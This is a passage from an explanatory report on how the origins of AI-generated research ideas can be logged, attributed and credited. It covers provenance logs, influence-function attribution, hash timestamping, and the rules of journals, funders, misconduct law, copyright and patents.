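Use does not imply derivation in PROV. If the model's input had also included a paper on pumps that the idea did not draw on, the record would have a third `used` statement but no third `wasDerivedFrom` statement. Software can write the `used` statements automatically because it controls what goes into the model's input. A `wasDerivedFrom` statement requires a judgement about where the idea came from, and if the model makes that judgement, the statement is only as reliable as the model. The "inspired_by" lists in Choi and Song's system are derivation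 statements of this kind, and some of them credited seeds that the method never drew on.

The eScience Center's *Provenance in the age of AI* (2026) introduces the AI Declaration Format, a machine-readable file describing how AI contributed to a paper, a program or a dataset. A shared format lets software search and merge thousands of records, but it doesn't ensure that they are accurate.

### What a complete log misses

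Ana's record could be accurate and still omit the most important precedent. For decades, water companies have used devices called leak noise correlators to locate leaks from differences in arrival time. A large model's training data probably included descriptions of these devices. Ana would see only a whale paper in the log and think her idea came from marine biology.

The gap is there however carefully the software keeps the log. An idea depends on three inputs:

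idea = f(request, retrieved documents, parameters)

The log can record the full request and every retrieved document. For what the model learned from its training text, which is stored in its parameters, the log can list only the model's name and version. In Choi and Song's experiment, the methods GPT-5 wrote without seeds scored nearly as well on novelty as the methods it wrote with seeds. A complete retrieval log for the methods written without seeds would list no documents.

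Ana could test whether the whale paper mattered by asking for 100 ideas with it and 100 without it. If 60 of the ideas used arrival times with the paper and 55 without it, the paper made little difference, and the model had probably learned the technique in training. If the count fell from 60 to 2 without the paper, the paper very likely supplied the technique. This test is easy to run, but it can't identify the training text that taught the model the technique. It can also miss a real source if another retrieved paper contains the same technique.

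A model's output sometimes identifies a source even when nobody asked for one. In *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, Huiberts describes popso, a program for finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send. Its developer built it with AI and advertised it as "written from scratch". A specialist from a competing project pointed out that parts of it came from two established programs, HiGHS and SCIP. Claude's comments in the code showed that it had used them as a direct reference. These comments were more informative than the announcement, but models can't be relied on to leave them.

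### Recording decisions during the work

Journals usually require authors to disclose that they used AI, but not to explain which of their decisions it affected. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (*PLOS Biology*, 3 December 2026), Trattner argues that disclosure is no longer enough because AI now helps researchers decide what to study. He proposes that, as they work, researchers keep a short record of the choices AI influenced so that others can check those choices later.

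Even a careful disclosure can omit the suggestions an author rejected. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, states that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples, search for legal precedent, recall words and help with the bibliography, and that he wrote all the text himself. This is much more specific than most disclosures, but a reader can't tell which of the model's examples he rejected. That hardly matters in an essay, but when a model proposes research questions, the rejected ones show whether the researcher chose among several or accepted the first.

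Ana's decision record might show that the model gave her six ideas, that she chose arrival times because her employer already owned microphones, and that she searched journals for precedents but not patents or trade manuals. That gap in her search would explain how she missed the correlators, and a retrieval log of the model's session would not show it.

The gap Trattner wants to close is wide in at least one field. UC OSPO Network's *Who did the thinking* reviews 547 environmental science papers that used language models between 2024 and 2026. They routinely name the model but almost never record which approaches it suggested, or which of these the researchers accepted, rejected or revised.

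*TRACE* (2026) describes TRACE-OS, a working prototype that keeps a fuller record. It records what a researcher asked an agent to do, what the agent chose, what someone checked and who accepted the result. If an agent revises an analysis, the record links the instruction to the new code, the resulting table and the decision to accept it. Work stays marked as unaccepted until someone accepts it. The developers of TRACE-OS have used it on their own proposal and taught it in workshops, but they don't claim that it improves research.

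The record has to begin early because memory is unreliable. Research Information's *As AI adoption grows, how should research record it?* warns that researchers who use AI informally at many stages may be unable to reconstruct what they did. Requarth (2026), in *Feels like thinking*, argues that even people who sincerely believe an idea was their own may be unable to tell whether it was. A note made at the time doesn't depend on that belief, but the researcher still has to notice the model's influence to record it.

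Keeping a full transcript would take a lot of time. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* points out that even modest use of a model can produce dozens of conversations and hundreds of prompts over one writing project. Someone then has to find them, remove private material and arrange the rest so readers can follow it. The article predicts that some otherwise honest researchers would avoid this work by not mentioning AI. Trattner's short record would take much less work, which is a good reason to prefer it.

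But a short record is also easier to falsify. Turner (2026) observes in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures* that honest authors have to explain themselves, while dishonest ones can leave the disclosure box unticked. No detector can show that an argument came from a model if the person who asked for it wrote every sentence alone. Data analysis is a partial exception. *DADR*, a file format for recording the choices behind an analysis, lets software check whether the code follows them, but there is no similar check for how a researcher chose a question.

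### Tracing an output back to its training text

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training text influenced a particular output, which retrieval logs don't show. The most direct method would be to retrain the model without one text and see what changed, but that would take far too much computing power for a large model, especially if repeated for millions of texts.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) explains that most modern methods instead rely on influence functions, which estimate the effect of giving one training text slightly more weight. For a training text z and an output y, the estimate is

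influence of z on y = g(y) · H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) is the change in the parameters that would make the text z more likely, and g(y) is the change that would make the output y more likely. H describes how the parameters affect one another's contribution to the model's errors. A large positive result means more weight on z would have made y more likely. H has an entry for every pair of parameters, which comes to 64 billion billion entries for a model with 8 billion parameters, so researchers use approximations.

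*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* proposes a method that doesn't need H. The method trains one copy of the model slightly toward the output and another slightly away from it. It then ranks training texts by how much the copies' errors on them change, with the most influential texts showing the largest changes.

These methods can find training text related to a large model's output. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the larger models, the most influential texts often shared a theme with the output rather than its exact words, which is encouraging for tracing ideas. But the measured influence fell almost to zero when the researchers reversed the order of key phrases, so a text that explains a technique in the opposite order from the output might appear to have had little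 influence on it.

The tests are still small compared with real training. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) tested its method on Llama 3 8B, with 500 outputs to trace and 99,642 text sequences of 512 tokens each, about 51 million tokens in total. Meta trained the model on more than 15 trillion tokens, roughly 300,000 times as many. The researchers also assumed, without checking, that their texts were part of the training data.

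To check each attribution, the researchers trained the model for one more step on the top-ranked text and measured how much more likely the output became. Their method beat simpler ones. However, a text the model had never seen could also pass this check if it was similar enough to the output. Passing is therefore better evidence that a text is relevant to the output than that the output came from it.

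Influence estimates can also be poor predictors of what happens when researchers remove or reweight training texts. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual results. Different methods can also give different answers, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim. Both parties in a dispute over credit should therefore agree on the method before anyone runs it.

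A simpler search works if the training text is public. The research institute Ai2 publishes the training text of its Olmo models, and its OLMoTrace tool finds passages in it that match a model's output word for word. A match is strong evidence of copied wording, but the search would miss a method described in new words. This search isn't possible for the leading commercial models, because their developers keep the training text private.

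Even a perfect measure of each training text's influence would not decide who deserves credit, because credit depends partly on who had the idea first. If 2,000 training texts describe leak correlators, removing any one would change almost nothing, so each would have an influence near zero. The inventor's original paper might score lower than a clear textbook chapter, because influence depends on what helped the model learn.

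### Proving a date without revealing the idea

Scientists faced the same choice between secrecy and priority long before AI. In 1676 Newton wrote a letter for Leibniz that included an anagram of a Latin sentence about his calculus. Newton could later unscramble it to prove what he had known, but Leibniz could learn almost nothing from it in the meantime.

A cryptographic hash does this much better. It turns any file into a short fingerprint, which is 64 characters long in the common SHA-256 version. Changing one comma in the file changes the fingerprint completely, and there is no practical way to work out the file from the fingerprint. A scientist can publish the fingerprint through an independent service that dates it, then reveal the file later. If the file is short enough to guess, such as a one-line conjecture, the scientist should add some random text before hashing it.

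The fingerprint proves that the file existed by that date, but not who wrote it, whether its contents are right or whether anyone else had the idea earlier. A cheat could deposit a thousand guesses and reveal only the one that came true, so anyone judging the claim should ask how many files the person deposited.

Buckmaster and Alpöge could have published a fingerprint of their Euler proof on 22 August, the day Lean confirmed it, without telling any AI company which approach was working. But the fingerprint would help only if other mathematicians agreed to count it, since it isn't a publication.

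### Who keeps the log, and who can read it?

An AI company usually holds the fullest record of what its system did, but it has a strong incentive to alter that record if it is embarrassing. A researcher who keeps the only copy has the same incentive. Either could deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's log with a university library, so that any later edit could be detected. This would not reveal embarrassing searches made from a different account.

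Most readers don't need the full log. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, suggests they need more specific information, such as which files an agent opened during an analysis. In a dispute, the two parties could choose a neutral specialist together to read the logs and answer agreed questions without showing either party the other's plans.

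Logs that stay with a provider may have more readers than a scientist expects. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. These are allegations, but a scientist should find out who can read a log before putting unpublished work in it.

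Publishing logs has a different risk. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (2026) used the histories of research projects on GitHub, where programmers store successive versions of their code, to recover ideas and experiments that the final papers had left out. Leading models predicted researchers' next decisions better with lessons from these histories than with lessons from the papers alone. The team also used the histories to train a smaller model. Open decision records would be excellent training material, so scientists who published them to protect their credit could end up giving models knowledge that no future log would trace back to them.

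How long to keep a log depends on when disputes arise. A model trained on a scientist's drafts might come out a year later, and the scientist might notice only after that that its output resembles them. Keeping logs for five years after publication would probably cover most cases. Deleting them immediately protects privacy, and Cao proposes giving users of AI platforms that option, but it leaves the provider with nothing to show an auditor. Researchers who choose immediate deletion should keep their own copy.

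### How much borrowing creates a duty to cite?

A numerical threshold for citation would be easy to apply but hard to defend. If a journal required authors to cite every retrieved paper with more than 10% of the measured influence on an idea, they would end up citing some papers mainly because of where the software had put them. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with eight papers, the paper in first place averaged more than 20% of the measured influence, even after the papers were shuffled.

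A better test would be whether the method would have to change without what the source supplied. Ana's idea wouldn't work without arrival times, so she should cite whoever supplied them. She needn't cite a paper that only suggested a better word for "leak", or a source for arithmetic that every engineer knows. People will disagree about cases in between, as they already do about citations.

A citation can also acknowledge that earlier work came first, even if the author didn't borrow from it. Once Ana learns about leak correlators, she should cite them even if the model had never encountered them. A log with no trace of them might show that she didn't copy, but her method still wouldn't be new.

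Logs could lead authors to fill reference lists with unearned citations. A system like PaperGym gives the model 21 seeds for each problem, and cautious authors might cite every one. In the STAMM example, that would add 11 seeds that even the model did not mark as used. Papers that search engines rank highly would receive most of these citations. Authors could avoid this by putting the full log in a separate file that is excluded from citation counts, and stating in the paper what they took from each source they cite.

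If readers treat a long log of retrieved sources as a sign of borrowing, researchers may turn off retrieval to make their ideas look original. The model would then rely on what it learned in training, which is much harder to trace.

### What the records would have settled for Navier–Stokes

A dated deposit would have settled little in OpenAI's dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge, because OpenAI already accepts that the pair got the forced Euler result first. It could have settled much more in the enzyme case, where the Copenhagen team's claim depends on when it had the finding.

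OpenAI's retrieval log could show whether and when its agents opened the papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and could confirm that they had not opened any of the pair's private files. Searching the log would require software, because the Navier–Stokes agents sent about 2.7 million messages, according to Popular AI. The 130 billion tokens they produced would take one person more than 3,000 working years to read. If OpenAI kept the only copy of the log, outsiders would also need some assurance that it was complete.

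The agents' own list of sources would add less, because OpenAI's paper already cites the published work on the strategy and an agent can't reliably report what it learned in training.

A decision record would have been the most useful for the argument over how much OpenAI's staff had helped. Dated notes would show who moved the agents to the forced version, why, and what they already knew about the pair's work. Buckmaster says Codex wrote the prompt he saw, so the record would need the instructions that people gave Codex as well as the prompts. The pair could keep the same kind of notes to show when they chose the forced route.

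The hardest question is whether the model learned from the pair's drafts, and current attribution methods could not answer it convincingly. An easier first step would be to check whether the drafts were in the training data. OpenAI could let an independent auditor search that data for distinctive passages and formulas from the drafts. The auditor would need the training dates of several versions of the model, because Popular AI reports that OpenAI brought in newer versions while the agents were working. The search could miss drafts that OpenAI had rewritten to remove personal details. If the auditor also inspected the rewriting process and still found nothing, that would support OpenAI's denial much better than an influence score would.

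## What do journals, funders and the law require?

Journals and research funders can set conditions only for people who want to publish or need money, so they cannot order OpenAI to let an auditor search its training data. Most of their rules on AI cover how people write papers and proposals. Fewer cover where an idea came from, and two of the largest American funders differ over what an applicant may safely admit.

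### Who may be an author

Journals largely agree that an AI system can't be an author. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, reasons that an AI can't take responsibility for a paper. Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026. Under ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, authors may not list an AI tool as an author or cite it as one, and people remain responsible for citing sources the tool left out.

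In *Frontiers in Genetics* in October 2026, Pennock, David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini defend the ban by distinguishing between causing something and being to blame for it. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop caused the damage, but people would blame the parent who wasn't watching. On this view, research agents are like the child because they can produce a hypothesis but don't understand moral duties and have no motive of their own to fulfil them. Pennock and his co-authors accept that some philosophers set a lower standard for blame, and that future systems might meet the stricter one used in the paper.

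Pennock and his co-authors want scientists to oversee an AI agent as they would a graduate student, expecting mistakes and correcting them throughout the project. They also want the paper to name the system and its version and state exactly what it did, such as whether it designed the experiments. After publication, the scientist should answer questions, correct errors and face any allegation of misconduct, including plagiarism by the agent.

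In *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) disputes COPE's premise. He accepts that an AI can't answer for a paper but argues that scientific authorship doesn't require this of people either. He has a point about large collaborations, where a statistician may be unable to defend the laboratory work. One of his options is to hold each author responsible only for their own contribution. Pennock and his co-authors reply that somebody has to answer when data turn out to be wrong. That is a good reason to require one accountable person, but a weaker reason to hold every author accountable for the whole paper.

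Authorship is harder to settle when an agent does nearly all the work and no person has done enough to qualify as an author. Pennock and his co-authors want people to contribute more in such cases, preferably from the start, though auditing the data or reproducing an experiment might be enough. The 2026 spanning-tree paper comes close to this situation, since its main ideas came from a model. ICMJE's general criteria for authorship don't require an author to have had the idea, because analysing or interpreting data can count instead. Readers can therefore learn from a byline who is accountable for a paper, but not who or what came up with its ideas.

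### Do journals ask who chose the question?

Most of the rules leave unclear whether authors must disclose that AI generated an idea. ICMJE asks authors to disclose which AI tool they used and for what purpose, but its examples are preparing, editing and reviewing manuscripts. A scientist who took her hypothesis from a model and then wrote the paper herself could reasonably think she had nothing to disclose. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* requires a published statement of which elements of the work AI generated. A hypothesis could be one of those elements, but an author thinking of text and figures may leave it out.

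In its *Information Note to Authors on the Use of AI in Article Preparation*, a journal on the Turkish platform DergiPark asks authors to describe any use of AI to generate or refine hypotheses. The norms in *AI and authorship*, from September 2026, extend disclosure to tools used during the research, including the version, the dates and the specific tasks.

The International Science Council (2026) has circulated a proposed minimum standard for disclosure that would cover the choice of research question. Authors would disclose any use of AI for a decision that an expert would normally make, even if a person later checked the result. Several minor uses could together require disclosure, but correcting spelling or grammar would not count.

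The University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research* offers its staff Resnik and Hosseini's disclosure scheme as a reference. Under the scheme, disclosure is mandatory when someone uses AI to formulate questions or hypotheses, but optional when they use it for feedback on ideas they already have. It is hard to separate the two uses. A researcher might bring a model a vague idea and accept one suggestion after another until little of the original remained, with no clear point at which feedback became formulation. A record of decisions kept at the time would help, but the researcher would still have to judge whether disclosure was mandatory.

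Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters in which only 3.3% to 5.7% of authors submitting manuscripts to journals disclosed using AI to prepare them. Among the disclosures to the JAMA Network's medical journals, 68% concerned correcting or refining language. More than half of researchers say in surveys that they use AI in their work. Much of that use needs no disclosure, but the difference is large enough to suggest that many authors don't disclose use that they should. Authors would probably comply even less with a rule requiring them to disclose AI-generated hypotheses, because AI use is harder for editors to spot in a hypothesis than in the style of a paragraph.

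### Plagiarism of ideas by someone who didn't know

American misconduct rules cover ideas. The Code of Federal Regulations defines plagiarism as "the appropriation of another person's ideas, processes, results, or words, without giving appropriate credit". The definition applies to research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the NIH. A finding of misconduct requires evidence that the researcher more likely than not departed significantly from accepted practice, and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

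Because the definition refers to "another person's" ideas, it leaves out ideas that come only from a model. A scientist who presents a chatbot's idea as her own misleads her readers, but under this definition she has plagiarised only if a person had the idea first. Ohio State University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines* apply the same reasoning to text. Under those guidelines, undisclosed AI writing in a paper or grant application is unacceptable but usually isn't plagiarism.

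The regulation also excludes authorship and credit disputes, so it would probably not cover an argument over how to divide credit for the Navier–Stokes result, even if federal health money had paid for the work. It might cover an allegation that someone had taken a method from Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts.

In May 2026 Hosseini and Resnik proposed changing definitions of misconduct to include acts committed when using generative AI. Hosseini's reason, quoted by Northwestern University, is that people who don't do their own background research and review the output may not know that a tool has plagiarised. The NSF had already made a similar change. For awards made on or after 8 December 2025, its *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) includes plagiarism committed through AI tools in the definition of misconduct.

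The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research, chose to apply the existing definition. Its guidance of August 2026 creates no new rules, but it advises researchers to check whether a model's ideas came from another person's work and to cite that work if they did. Disclosing the use of AI can help a researcher's defence but doesn't guarantee its success. *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*, from the consultancy Ankura, adds that ORI doubts how well plagiarism software works on AI-generated proposals and papers, so committees may have to investigate more thoroughly.

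Some users can't find out where an idea came from, however hard they try. In *The Provenance Problem*, Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) imagine a scholar whose chatbot writes a paragraph that closely follows an obscure 1975 paper by Smith, whom she has never heard of. If she had pasted Smith's paper into the prompt, she would be careless not to cite it. But the model absorbed the argument in training, so perhaps nobody can trace the link.

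Earp and colleagues argue that this is wrong in two ways, because the scholar gets credit she hasn't earned and Smith loses credit for her own work. If the scholar published every prompt and draft, she would no longer get undeserved credit, but Smith would still go uncited. Other researchers would also be worse off. If García had found an error in Smith's argument in 1978 and Müller had repaired it in 1981, people who met the argument without Smith's name would have to rediscover both the error and the repair.

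How badly this wrongs Smith depends partly on whether her paper affected the model. Earp and colleagues concede that the match could be a coincidence if the paper is obscure.

The objection doesn't defeat Hosseini and Resnik's proposal, because a finding of misconduct would still require at least recklessness. Resnik and Hosseini regard it as reckless to use AI in research without reviewing its output, but rereading the paragraph would not have led the scholar to Smith. There have also been only a few findings based on recklessness alone, according to *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*. The new wording would therefore stop users from blaming the tool, while leaving a user who had searched seriously in no more danger than before. Smith still needs a correction, and a journal can add a citation without deciding whether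 anyone was at fault.

*The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI* proposes that research communities set standards in advance and enforce them without having to prove plagiarism. For ideas, such a standard might require researchers to search for earlier work under several descriptions of the same method and record the search. Checking for a record is much easier than establishing someone's state of mind. However, a researcher with an original idea could get into trouble for not keeping a record, while someone who searched badly but kept good records would not.

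### What funders accept as an applicant's own idea

The NIH has an unusually strict rule about ideas. Since September 2025 it has refused to consider applications if AI has substantially developed them or any of their sections. NIH (2026) repeated the rule in May, explaining that it does not consider such applications the applicants' original ideas. If it detects AI after making an award, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity, according to a passage the University of Maine quotes.

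The rule concerns ideas, but the NIH's staff and reviewers see only text. If a scientist takes her hypothesis from a model and writes it up herself, the text will show no trace of the model. Yet a scientist could lose her application because a model drafted the background section, even if the hypothesis was her own. The NIH allows AI for "limited aspects" of an application, but its reminder doesn't define "substantially."

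The same reminder tells applicants to describe clearly how they used AI in developing an application, and that description could become evidence against it. The NSF also wants applicants to explain their use of AI in the project description, and the University of Arizona warns that leaving it out may lead to questions about misconduct. A biologist whose central question came from a model could say so to the NSF, but saying so to the NIH might end her application. Qian and colleagues found that NIH proposals with more AI use were somewhat more likely to win funding, so some applicants will be tempted to use AI without disclosing it.

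Funders protect unpublished ideas more directly through their rules for reviewers. The NIH prohibits reviewers from using generative AI for their critiques. The NSF bars them from uploading proposals to tools it hasn't approved because, once information leaves the agency through such a tool, the NSF "loses the ability to protect it from further release", according to the memo quoted in MeriTalk's *NSF Issues Guidance for Use of GenAI in Proposal Process*. Wellcome and several other British funders adopted a similar ban in a joint statement in 2023. The ICMJE is less strict about manuscripts, which editors and reviewers may upload if the AI system keeps them confidential or the authors agree.

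These bans bind reviewers and editors, and would not have helped Buckmaster and Alpöge, who put their own drafts into Codex.

### Limits on the number of submissions

Some institutions also limit how many submissions each person can make, whether or not they used AI. The NIH accepts no more than six applications a year from one principal investigator, partly because AI tools have increased the number of applications it receives. On 1 October 2026 the preprint server arXiv restricted each submitter to two papers a month. It called the cap a stopgap in its announcement, "Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI". Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more thin papers on narrow subjects.

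Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, Times Higher Education reported in "Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap" (November 2026). October is a day longer than September, so submissions per day rose by only about 1%, compared with the 3% a month that would double submissions in two years. One month of data is too little to show whether the cap slowed the growth. The cap may have little effect on the total, because it restricts only people who would have submitted more than two papers, and their co-authors may be able to submit some of the rest.

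Both limits apply regardless of where the ideas came from. A researcher with three good results in October has to hold one back, even though a single borrowed idea would be well within both limits.

### Copyright and patents

Copyright law is a poor guide to what counts as plagiarism. *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI* distinguishes copyright law, which protects the economic incentive to create new works, from the rules against plagiarism, which protect honesty about where material came from. It also distinguishes both from scholarly standards such as knowing the relevant literature. An author can breach any one of these without breaching the others.

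In the United States, copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself, and the Copyright Act expressly excludes methods, principles and discoveries. The Supreme Court made this distinction in *Baker v. Selden* (1879), when it held that Charles Selden's copyright in a book explaining a bookkeeping system did not stop other people from using the system. A scientist whose method appears in an AI proposal likewise has no copyright in the method, however closely the steps match, though she may have a claim if the model reproduces her sentences or figures.

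A patent can protect a method that is new, useful and not obvious. Nobody can patent a theorem or a research question, so most of what an ideation system produces is ineligible until someone turns it into a practical process or product.

American patent law also requires an inventor to be a human being, as a federal appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had applied for patents on a drinks container and a flashing light, naming his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor of both. The court left open what happens when a person invents something with AI's help.

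In February 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance that applied a test for joint inventors to AI-assisted inventions, under which it looked for a significant human contribution. In November 2025, it withdrew that guidance and told examiners to treat AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. A person now counts as the inventor if she conceived the invention, meaning she formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. The test for joint inventors applies only when more than one person is involved.

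This works well when a scientist devises a process and uses a model to check the details. If the model supplies the whole process and the scientist only recognises that it is good, it is hard to see how she conceived it, and a patent is not valid without a human inventor. She has an incentive to overstate her part, and examiners normally accept the inventors an applicant names.

Patent law handles untraceable sources better than the misconduct rules do. An earlier publication that describes the invention can defeat a patent, whether or not the applicant ever saw it or her AI model ever processed it.

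### One borrowed method under all the rules

Suppose Lena, a biologist with NIH funding, asks a model how to keep donated kidneys usable for longer. It suggests cooling them in two stages and flushing them with a sugar solution in between. Ruiz described the same method in different terms in a 1994 paper, but the model gives no source, and Lena doesn't find the paper when she searches for an afternoon. She tests the method, writes a paper and a new grant application in her own words, and applies for a patent, after which Ruiz sends her his paper.

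| Rules on | Before Ruiz writes | After Ruiz writes |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Lena can be an author and the model can't | No change |
| Disclosure | Medical journals' rules leave the model's role in the idea unclear; the proposed international minimum would have her disclose it | No change |
| Misconduct | Her search makes a finding of recklessness unlikely | If she presents the method as new again, she may be plagiarising |
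| Grant applications | The NIH may reject hers, because the central idea came from AI | No change |
| Preprints | One paper is within arXiv's limit | No change |
| Copyright | Ruiz has no claim, because Lena copied none of his wording | No change |
| Patents | Lena may not count as the inventor | The 1994 paper can defeat her patent |

Journals and federal agencies agree that Lena is responsible for the paper and that she should cite Ruiz once she knows about him. They disagree about whether she could use the model's idea, so a journal could publish the result of a project that the NIH would have declined to consider.

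No rule in the table gives Ruiz the citations he missed or requires the model's developer to do anything when the next user asks the same question. The journals' and funders' rules also would not apply to Lena if she worked for a company without federal funding and announced the method on its website.

Ruiz would be even worse off if he had never published the method and had only discussed it with the same company's chatbot, and the model had learned it from him. Lena would then have no paper to find. His private notes would not normally defeat her patent application, so he would have to file his own and show that she got the invention from him, which would mean tracing it through the company's training data. The misconduct definition covers unpublished ideas, but Lena did not knowingly take anything. Ruiz's complaint would be against the company, and he may have agreed to the training when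 he accepted its terms of service.
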